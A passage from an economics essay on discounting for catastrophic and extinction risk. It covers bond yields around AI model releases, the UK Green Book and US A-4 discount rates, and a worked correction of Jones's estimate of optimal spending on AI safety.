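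Delay can also help by giving people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. Gan cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), who favour slower adoption when society is still learning about a technology's harms and the damage is irreversible. If people could undo the harm, they might learn just as much by using the technology and stopping when something went wrong.

The second model in the previous section illustrates the value of such information. Suppose an AI that would raise growth to 10% has a one-time extinction probability of either zero or 8%, with equal odds. At the average of 4%, adopting the AI at once is worthwhile and gives an expected welfare of 328, as before. If five years of research would reveal which probability is right, people could wait and adopt the AI only if it was safe, which would raise expected welfare to 331.8. Waiting means giving up about three years'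 worth of consumption if the AI turns out to be safe, but it lets people avoid an 8% extinction risk that isn't worth taking.

### Thorstad's objections to the time of perils

Thorstad's version of the time of perils hypothesis, as Harris summarises it, requires the high risk to last less than 50 centuries, then fall below 1% a century and stay there for a very long time. Some writers expect growing wisdom to bring this about, as humanity learns to cooperate or to care more about later generations. Thorstad doubts that either change would be large enough. Some countries already contain about 15% of the world's population, so better coordination among the rest may not reduce the risk much. Governments are also unlikely to become much more patient than their voters.

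He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, but raises three objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of it. First, the model makes risk depend on consumption, but the worst dangers, such as engineered diseases, plausibly come from technology. Second, it assumes that enough safety work will reduce the risk, which may be false even for asteroids, because the technology that deflects them could also direct them at the Earth. Third, real governments may not follow the best policy.

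Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. The model does answer his first objection, because the hazard now rises with technology itself, but it doesn't answer the second, because the condition ε > α assumes that a society can always make itself safer by spending more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that without this condition catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Growiec and Prettner's own calculations use hazards that either keep rising as the economy grows or rise towards a fixed limit, and neither kind allows lasting survival.

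In the model, even a very impatient planner can reduce the hazard, which partly answers the third objection. But the model has only one planner, and Growiec and Prettner say a lack of coordination could prevent the decline. Suppose ten equal countries each control a separate source of danger and care only about their own residents. By the rule h = 1/(εV), each accepts a hazard of 0.15% a year at today's income, so together they face at least 1.5%, ten times what a single planner would accept. The hazard would still fall as they grew richer. But if the lack of coordination multiplied a cumulative risk of 0.5 by ten, the chance of lasting survival would drop from 61% to under 1%.

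There is little evidence yet of sacrifices on the scale the model requires. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out spending that also prevents smaller disasters, as well as the cost of regulation. We estimate that the hazard in their simulation takes more than 600 years to fall from its peak to below 1% a century, even with the planner's much larger sacrifices.

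In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader objects that most people who believe in the time of perils expect advanced AI to end it, an argument Thorstad mentions only in a footnote. Another replies that even an AI that permanently halved the risk, from 20% to 10% a century, would raise the value of the future only from 4 centuries to 9. A single reduction, however large, still leaves the cumulative risk X infinite. The survival factor levels off above zero only if the hazard keeps falling towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

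## Test rates borrowed from markets and official guidance

Most analysts take a discount rate from government bond yields or an official manual rather than estimate time preference, growth and the extinction hazard themselves. Such a rate works well enough for a small public project, but it combines several quantities into one number, and analysts appraising a catastrophe usually have to separate them.

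### What a bond yield contains

An inflation-linked government bond pays a fixed amount of purchasing power, so its yield measures the real interest rate. In June 2026, British bonds of this kind yielded 1.7% a year over 10 years, 2.2% over 20 and 30 years, and 2.0% over 40 years. These figures come from *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review commissioned by the British Treasury.

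Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, ask how such yields would respond if investors expected AI either to raise world economic growth above 30% a year or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have little reason to save, so lenders demand a higher rate in both cases. In the formula r = ρ + h + ηg, a rise in either g or h raises r. With ρ = 1%, h = 0 and η = 1, growth of 1% gives a rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

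Real rates over 30 to 50 years were far below that level when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) first made the argument in *AGI and the EMH*. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

A low yield may thus be evidence against both extremes, but we cannot tell from the yield alone how much of it comes from growth and how much from fear of extinction. The table shows three ways to get 2.2% with ρ = 0.5% and η = 1.5 (our arithmetic).

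| Expected growth | Feared extinction hazard | Real yield | Value of humanity's future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13% | 0% | 2.2% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 0.95% | 2.2% | 69 |
| 0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 45 |

Unlike a bond trader, someone who wants to value the prevention of extinction needs to know which row is right, because the values in the last column differ by a factor of more than four.

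Fear of a disaster that people would survive lowers the yield on safe bonds, by about three percentage points in Gollier's example. Investors could therefore fear both extinction and economic collapse without yields changing.

### How closely yields follow growth

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and a survey of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Where expected GDP growth over the next ten years was one percentage point higher, the yield on inflation-linked bonds was 0.60 points higher. In a larger sample, which used ordinary bond yields minus expected inflation, the difference was only 0.19 points.

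They put more trust in changes over time. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 depending on the data and the period. In the simplest model this slope is η, and 0.53 is far below the average of 1.4 given by surveyed economists. If growth went from 2% to 10%, a slope of 0.53 would add about 4 points to the discount rate, compared with 12 points at η = 1.5.

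Neither number is a reliable forecast. Expected growth in the sample changed by much less than eight points, and measurement error probably biases the estimated slope towards zero. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues planned a causal test based on patents but had not completed it by the 2023 draft, so this evidence is correlational.

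The evidence on extinction is less direct, since it comes mostly from people who faced their own deaths. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where an AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not establish how much bond yields would rise if investors feared extinction.

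### Yields after new AI models

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading AI companies released new models. If investors took the releases as news of faster growth or greater danger, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower three weeks later.

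The July 2026 version, retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus afterwards expected general AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, but not around the other 13. A fall as large as the one around the 17 releases would be very unlikely by chance over a window of 15 trading days on either side (p = 0.007, after correcting for the number of bonds tested). Over 30 trading days on either side, p is 0.04 in one test and 0.12 in another that makes weaker assumptions about release dates.

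In a standard model with η = 2, the average release must have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an abundance so great that money no longer matters, because a bond payment is worthless in either case. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the low yields of the time. Andrews and Farboodi also find that ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which a change in the probability of extreme outcomes cannot explain by itself.

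They therefore consider explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while reducing the wages of people who rely on safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who builds a model of this kind. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe rate falls to near zero.
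- Rich households save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, more money goes into safe assets.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose. The price of insurance against a US default should then have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in it.

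The type of model may also matter. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Other market data suggest more optimism about growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

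We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, but Maresca's model gives a particular reason to be careful about borrowing a rate. With growth of 11%, ρ = 0.5% and η = 1.5, the Ramsey rate in the model is 17%, while the bond yield is close to zero. The two differ because bondholders do not get the average growth.

### When growth means new goods

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth less to richer people. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker objects that growth consists partly of new and better goods. If televisions keep the same price but improve greatly, a dollar may buy more enjoyment in the future than now. People would then want to save more, so AI could lower interest rates.

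Chow and colleagues accept that marginal utility could stay high forever even as consumption grows without limit, citing Trammell's result that new goods can keep it high. Expected growth would then not change the real rate, but expected extinction would still raise it.

One way to include the objection is to let new goods raise the marginal utility of consumption by a further q per cent a year. The rate becomes

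r = ρ + h + ηg − q.

With ρ = 0.5%, h = 0, η = 1.5, g = 2% and q = 3%, the growth term disappears and r is 0.5%. The first section's example of a $1 million loss in a hundred years is then worth $607,000 today instead of $30,000. Nobody has a good estimate of q for technologies that do not exist yet, so this calculation tests how much the objection could matter.

Statisticians already try to count a better television at the same price as a fall in prices, so the improvement in Decker's example appears in g, and the Ramsey rule applies to it as usual. The objection is stronger for goods that make something possible for the first time, such as the first effective treatment for a disease, because price indices include a product only after it has gone on sale.

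The dispute matters less for deaths, because marginal utility at the date of the loss cancels out. New goods can still make a year of life better, but the analyst does not need to know q.

### A feared danger raises the rate used against it

Suppose that investors come to fear an extinction hazard of 5% a year. With ρ = 0.5% and a growth term of 3%, the real interest rate rises to 8.5%. A government is considering a policy that would remove the hazard completely, and its analysts take the discount rate from the bond market. At 8.5%, a benefit in 20 years is worth 18% of its face value. At 3.5%, the rate that would apply once the danger was gone, it is worth 50%. (These figures and the table below are our arithmetic.)

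The market rate is correct for a bond that pays in 20 years. The payment would be worth 50% of its face value today if someone were certain to be alive to receive it, but the chance of that is only 37%, so it is worth 18%. The policy raises that chance to 100%, but the analysts discounted its benefits as if it were still 37%, an error that grows with the danger the policy removes.

| Feared hazard | Market rate | Value of $1 in 20 years at the market rate | Value once the policy has removed the hazard |
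|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1% | 4.5% | $0.41 | $0.50 |
| 5% | 8.5% | $0.18 | $0.50 |
| 10% | 13.5% | $0.07 | $0.50 |

If the policy only halved the 5% hazard, the right discount rate for its benefits would be 6%, which gives a present value of 30 cents. The analyst should therefore subtract the feared hazard from the market rate and model survival separately, using an estimate of h from another source.

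A bond yield is still useful for estimating the government's borrowing costs. It can also serve as the discount rate for a small project, such as a road, that the danger would destroy but that has no effect on the danger. But most bonds mature within a few decades, so an appraisal that covers centuries needs another basis for the rate in later years.

### The UK Green Book

The Green Book is the British government's manual for appraising policies and projects. Its discount rate for the first 30 years is 3.5%, and HM Treasury's supplementary guidance *Discounting* (2026) breaks it down as follows. (The Treasury uses ρ for the sum of the first two rows.)

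| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% |
| Allowance for catastrophic risk | 1.0% |
| Growth term, ηg, with η = 1 and g = 2% | 2.0% |
| Total | 3.5% |

The Treasury describes the 1% allowance as covering unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also includes a small premium because most projects bring larger benefits when people are richer. The allowance should not be read as an extinction hazard, because a hazard of 1% a year would be ten times the Stern Review's and would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century. The allowance may suit a railway, but it is wrong for a programme that prevents disasters, since the programme is connected with the risk and may bring its largest benefits when people are poor.

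The Treasury's discount rate falls for later years because its components are uncertain. The Treasury sets a separate, lower rate for effects on health and life. For appraisals that extend beyond 50 years, it also asks for a second calculation without pure time preference.

| Years from now | Standard rate | Health and life | Test with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% | 2.57% |
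| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% | 2.14% |
| 126–200 | | | 1.71% |
| 201–300 | | | 1.29% |
| After 300 | | | 0.86% |

The Treasury leaves the growth term out of its health rate on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value to people as their incomes rise, which agrees with the cancellation derived earlier. Over 50 years, the standard rates reduce a benefit to 20% of its undiscounted value, while the health rates reduce it to 50%. Over 100 years, they reduce it to 5% and 28% respectively.

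A life-year in 50 years counts for 50% of one today if its value is held constant and discounted at the health rate, and 53% if its value rises by 2% a year and is discounted at the standard rate, so either method is acceptable on its own. Combining the health rate with the rising value would repeat an error from the earlier spreadsheet and make a life-year in 50 years count for a third more than one today.

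The discounting guidance has no procedure for human extinction, for losses large enough to change marginal utility, or for policies that change growth. The test with ρ = 0 does little to address these cases. It raises the weight on a benefit in 100 years only from 5% to 8%, because the rate still includes growth and the catastrophe allowance.

### What the 2026 review would change

Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the 3.5% rate with 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% premium for the risk of a typical project. To get the risk-free rate, they lower g to 1.5%, raise η to 1.25 and keep ρ at 0.5%. They also drop the catastrophe allowance, which raised the rate, and instead subtract 0.5 points for rare economic disasters, as the theory of precaution implies. The result is 1.875%, which they round to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines.

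Projects that protect society in its worst years would get a rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom call these social insurance and give pandemic preparedness as an example. A benefit arriving in 50 years would be valued at 52% of its size under the social-insurance rates and 25% under the new standard rates, compared with 20% under today's rates.

They would abolish the health rate. Departments would instead put a money value on health in each year, let that value rise over time, and discount it like any other benefit. They suggest growth of about 2% a year as a possible default until better estimates are available. Their other numbers give a similar figure. With g = 1.5%, η = 1.25 and today's v of 6, multiplying g by η + 1/v gives initial growth in the value of a life-year of about 2.1% a year.

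Pandemic programmes would need more care. If the value of a life-year rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, a life-year in 30 years counts for 16% more than one today. The lower rate is meant for benefits that arrive when people are poor, but in those futures the money value of life will not have risen by 2% a year. An analyst should use a value of life that matches income in each scenario. Otherwise the appraisal will use a discount rate that assumes people are poor and a value of life that assumes the same people are rich.

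The social-insurance rate also doesn't solve the problem of extinction, because it depends on the fact that survivors of a collapse would value extra consumption highly, and extinction leaves no survivors. The review's other proposals are more relevant to extinction. It recommends analyzing welfare explicitly, instead of relying on a table of rates, for horizons beyond 125 years and for the largest projects, including "transformational" ones. An appraisal could then compare whole growth paths.

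The 3.5% rate was still in force when Freeman and Groom reported in June 2026. Anyone starting a British appraisal should check the government's response in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) before choosing between the two sets of rates.

### US Circular A-4

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. The September 2003 version requires agencies to report results at real discount rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rate is based on the long-run real return on government debt, and represents how people trade present for future consumption. The higher rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and is meant for regulations that mainly displace investment. At 3%, $1 million received in 50 years is worth $228,000 today, compared with $34,000 at 7%.

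A revision in November 2023 replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single rate of 2%, again based on government bonds, and lower rates for the distant future. At 2%, the same $1 million is worth $372,000. In January 2025, an executive order instructed the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. The starting point for an American appraisal in 2026 is therefore 3% and 7%, but the guidance changed twice in little more than a year, so an agency should confirm that no later instruction applies.

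The 2003 circular has no separate discount rate for health, on the grounds that money not spent on saving lives today could be invested to save more lives later. As explained earlier, this works only if the cost of saving a life stays low as people get richer. At 3%, an agency can offset most of the discounting of future lives by letting the value of life rise. That rate is consistent with ρ = 0.5%, g = 2% and η = 1.25, under which the value of a life-year initially rises by about 2.8% a year. At 7%, the same rise still leaves the present value of saving a life falling by about 4% for each year of delay. No plausible ρ accounts for that, so the 7% result is a poor guide to the value of preventing future deaths.

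For effects on later generations, the circular allows an additional calculation at a lower but positive rate. It also calls for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's economic effects exceed $1 billion a year, and agencies could use that analysis to model catastrophes. But it provides no method for valuing extinction or choosing between growth paths.

### Working within a fixed rate

An analyst who has to use an official rate can still correct most of these errors. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to the benefits, which the analyst usually has more freedom to change.

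For large losses, the analyst can again count the whole fall in welfare. With the Green Book's η = 1, halving consumption for a year is as bad as losing 69% of that year's consumption at its original marginal value, and a 90% fall is as bad as losing 2.3 years' worth.

If a policy changes growth, the analyst can compare total welfare with and without the policy, convert the difference into today's consumption, and enter it in year 0. Official rates do not discount year 0 amounts, so the result does not depend on a rate that assumes 2% growth. The appraisal should show the full calculation, because ministers would otherwise see one large number without knowing where it came from.

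Suppose a programme halves an annual extinction hazard of 0.1% in a country of 70 million people. The chance that the population or its successors will be alive in year 50 rises from 95.1% to 97.5%, which adds 1.7 million expected life-years in that year. Discounted at the British health rates, these are equivalent to about 840,000 life-years today. The catastrophe allowance in the rate still reduces this figure, so the appraisal should also report the undiscounted 1.7 million.

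An analysis that stops where the official schedules end can also leave out most of the benefit. The British health rates run to year 125. If the 0.1% hazard is halved permanently and ρ = 0, only 3.7 of the 1,000 expected years gained occur by then. Even with ρ = 0.5%, that period includes only 2.5 of the 15 discounted years gained. Stopping at year 125 therefore affects the result much more than choosing between 3% and 3.5%, so analysts should report the later years on a separate line.

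## A full appraisal: spending to reduce extinction risk from AI

The earlier discussion of AI was about whether to adopt it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway, and asks how much they should spend to make it less likely to kill them. The answer has attracted attention for its size, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports as at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Working through the calculation shows how much of this figure depends on the discount rate and how much on other inputs.

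### The model and its three factors

In Jones's model, people have an income y, spend x of it on safety, and consume the rest. After a period of T years, humanity goes extinct with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the remaining welfare of their lives, V, which a factor β discounts to the present. People choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) βV.

They should keep spending until the welfare they lose from one more dollar equals the welfare it is expected to save:

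u′(c) = −p′(x) βV.

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this first-order condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

The risk, p(x), is the probability of extinction when spending is x. Effectiveness is the percentage by which this risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the discounted welfare of a person's remaining years, expressed in years of current consumption.

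For a quick estimate, Jones multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 to get spending of 1.8% of income. The 180 is the $10 million value of a statistical life divided by consumption of $56,000 per person. In slides from July 2025, Jones gets the same 1.8% from an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Nobody has measured the effectiveness or the risk, and very different pairs of values give the same budget.

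### The published results

The full calculation assumes that the danger comes in ten years and that the probability of extinction is 1% with no safety spending. Money can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A typical 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger comes, so the 180 falls to 135. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 a year then reduces it to 122.

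With η = 2, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

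In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero. This happens when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones gives an approximate test, under which people should spend nothing if

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × T × (value of removing all of it) < 1.

The value is measured in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. The product would fall below 1 if the initial risk were ten times lower, or if either the removable share or the effect of a year's GDP were five times lower.

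### Ten years of spending, counted once

These results fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth 0.40 years (0.33% of 122 years), so people would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.61 years of consumption.

The problem seems to be that the March 2025 draft, which contains the full calculation, mixes time units. It measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, so the sacrifice is counted only once, although people make it in each of ten years. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 have the same inputs and simulation results. To correct the mismatch, we multiply u(y − x) by ten, or equivalently divide the right-hand side of the three-factor formula by ten. The factor T then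 disappears from the test for zero spending, and the product falls from 3 to 0.3.

By our calculations, the first dollar in the main case then buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so people who care only about those now alive should spend nothing. The best amount would also be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations. The next table shows how the published result changes with each input, and what the first dollar buys after the correction. We calculated the row without time preference and the last column.

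| Change from the main case | Published best spending, share of GDP a year | Corrected benefit of the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| No time preference over the ten years | 16.9% | $0.47 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
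| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | $1.55 |

After the correction, spending is justified only in the last row. But a higher initial risk would justify spending in other cases too. The published 15.8% is correct for an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% is correct for a risk of 5%. If the initial risk is below about 2.4%, people should spend nothing.

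Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those answers were not forecasts for the next ten years. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade if spread evenly. The recommendation therefore depends on how much of the risk falls within the next ten years.

A smaller mismatch also raises the results. The model sets consumption equal to GDP, but the value of life is a multiple of consumption while the budget is a share of GDP. Dividing the $10 million value of life by GDP per person, about $85,000, would give a multiple of 118 instead of 180.

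### Where the discount rate enters

The discount rate matters little if only people alive today count. Setting ρ to zero over the ten-year wait raises the benefit by about 11%, whereas doubling the initial risk doubles it. The $10 million already reflects how people discount their own later years, so the analyst does not discount those years again. Using the Ramsey rate would distort the result more. With ρ = 1%, η = 2 and growth of 2%, the Ramsey rate is 5%, which would reduce the 135 years to 82, instead of the 122 obtained by discounting at ρ alone.

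The curvature of utility, η, also has a limited effect. It affects how quickly further sacrifices become painful, but it doesn't change whether the first dollar is worth spending, because the value of life is measured directly. In the published calculation, raising η from 1 to 3 lowers the best amount to spend from 18% to 14% of GDP.

Time preference matters far more when future people are counted. With a constant population and v = 6, the value of everyone's future is 6/(ρ + h) years of consumption per person now alive. The table compares the results we calculated for h = 0.1%. The last two columns count all ten years of spending, and the last column also assumes the main case's initial risk of 1%.

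| Whose lives count | Value of what extinction would destroy, in years of consumption | Present value if the danger comes in ten years | Cut in risk needed to justify $100 billion a year for ten years | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 180 | 122 | 0.043 points | 0% |
| Everyone, ρ = 1% | 545 | 489 | 0.011 points | 6% |
| Everyone, ρ = 0 | 6,000 | 5,940 | 0.0009 points | 32% |

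Lowering ρ from 1% to zero makes the future 11 times as valuable. Deciding to count future people at ρ = 1% triples the value before any change in the discount rate. (The 180 implies a v of 4.5, because Jones uses higher consumption here than in the earlier paper. With that v, the other two values would be 409 and 4,500.)

An official who counts everyone at ρ = 0 therefore has to choose the discount rate and the hazard from other dangers very carefully. An official who counts only the living would do better to spend that time estimating the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it.

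### A case that does not depend on the far future

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take risks of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war from Ord's estimates for the next century, and combine them into 17%, or 1.85% for the next ten years if the risk is the same every decade. Since at least five in nine people would die, an American's chance of being killed in that decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

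Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value used by the US Department of Transportation, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7%, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes the cost-benefit test without counting anyone else.

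Combining the 7% rate with a constant value of life is the first error in the earlier spreadsheet, but here it makes the estimate more cautious. Shulman and Thornley get a benefit more than 20 times the cost with inputs they consider more reasonable. Most of the increase comes from assuming the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which multiplies the benefit by five. A higher value of life multiplies it by 1.7, and a 3% discount rate multiplies it by less than 1.5.

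Shulman and Thornley have little direct evidence for the reduction in risk they assume. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Under the assumptions of Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, a twelfth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for each American's risk of death. This difference largely explains why their appraisal supports spending and Jones's, once corrected, does not.

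The package also consists mostly of pandemic measures. It includes about $176 billion for biodefence and $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater, but at most $10 billion for AI. Shulman and Thornley note that the risk of another disease like COVID-19 could justify the pandemic measures. That strengthens their case for the whole package, but provides little evidence about what another dollar of AI safety spending would achieve.

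### Should government policy rest on future generations?

Shulman and Thornley say that counting all future people could justify sacrifices such as cuts to pensions and medical care, or underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world. They argue that a democratic government could not maintain such a policy. They therefore want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and people who care about the far future to persuade others to pay voluntarily to protect it. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe.

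They expect such a policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future. They argue that the best measures would pass both tests, and that each measure makes the next less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease spreads and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance alone lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25.

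This argument works if cheap and effective measures exist, but in the corrected version of Jones's main case they do not. A government that counts only the living spends nothing and leaves the risk at 1%, while one that counts everyone at ρ = 0 spends 32% of GDP and lowers it to 0.55%. So how much the far future matters for policy depends on how effective spending is. Shulman and Thornley's claim that too little has been tried is better supported, since they put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year.

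### What the money would buy

Jones lists the evidence on how well safety spending works, and the amount people currently spend, as open questions. The spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), points out that people who work on AI safety often accuse each other of increasing the danger. The commenter worries that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world less safe than spending nothing.

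An appraisal can include the possibility that the programme raises the risk. If the appraisal counts only people alive today, spending $100 billion a year for ten years has to lower the risk by 0.043 points to be worthwhile. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the programme raises the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. The expected reduction is then a third of the intended one, so the intended reduction has to be about 0.13 points.

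Economist Joshua Gans objects that money may not be the main cost. In *I think we will be ok*, he says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that people won't do this because AI is too valuable. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari makes the related point that the model treats safety spending as separate from AI development, while most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that development.

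In the earlier model of whole growth paths, with ρ = 2% and η = 2, slowing down AI so that 10% growth starts one year later costs people about 0.65 years of today's consumption. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the one-time extinction probability by about 0.2 percentage points. That is hard to achieve if the risk is 1%, but easy if the risk is 20% and safety researchers can use the year well.

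*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a choice between two sources of compute for safety work. In its main comparison, taking compute from other research reduces the hazard by 22–28% more than taking the same amount from customers. The level of risk is much less certain than this comparison, but a model of this kind can still help a company decide where to find resources.

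Because effectiveness is so uncertain, an official should first work out how much a programme would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, then ask specialists whether it could. A single best budget hides that question, and so do claims based on willingness to pay. Growiec and Prettner conclude that there is "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety because a planner would pay so much to avoid extinction. That amount is the upper limit on what people should pay for safety, and they should pay it only if the spending would actually make them safe.

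### From small risks to extinction

Estimates of the value of a statistical life are often based on changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Multiplying it by $10 million gives $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income and more than most people could pay at once. With η = 2 and a life valued at 180 years of consumption, people would give up 64% of one year's consumption to avoid the risk, compared with the 180% that simple multiplication gives. If they could spread the payment over ten years, they would give up 15% a year, close to the 18% from simple multiplication. The size of the payment is therefore a serious problem only if people have to pay it quickly.

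It is harder to say whether extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what society pays to avoid it. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of a devastating strike on the country by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the same horizon. With her figure, spending $100 billion a year would have to lower the risk from AI by 0.43 percentage points to break even, almost half of the 1% in the main case.

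But actual spending is poor evidence of what the lives are worth. Chevalier herself calls the need for significant investment "incontrovertible", and suggests the public may not understand very small probabilities. Countries also have a reason to let others pay. The United States can give its own citizens priority for a vaccine, but if it prevents extinction, every country benefits. If it restrained its own AI companies, other countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage.

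The result therefore depends on whose lives a government counts, even if it leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With their cautious inputs, it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Lashkari raises other objections as discussant of the paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research. The wording of the questions may bias surveys of AI experts, and he quotes critics who think the surveys focus too much on extinction. People may also dislike not knowing the probability of extinction and choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. If estimates ranged from 1% to 10%, such people would use 10%, and optimal spending in the corrected model would be 15.8% of GDP.

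He also notes that people learn about the danger while they develop AI, and that a catastrophe might leave everyone alive but concentrate power in a few hands or take away most people's work. The model allows only for normal life or extinction, so an analyst would have to value these other outcomes as a fall in the survivors' welfare.

### A reviewer's checklist

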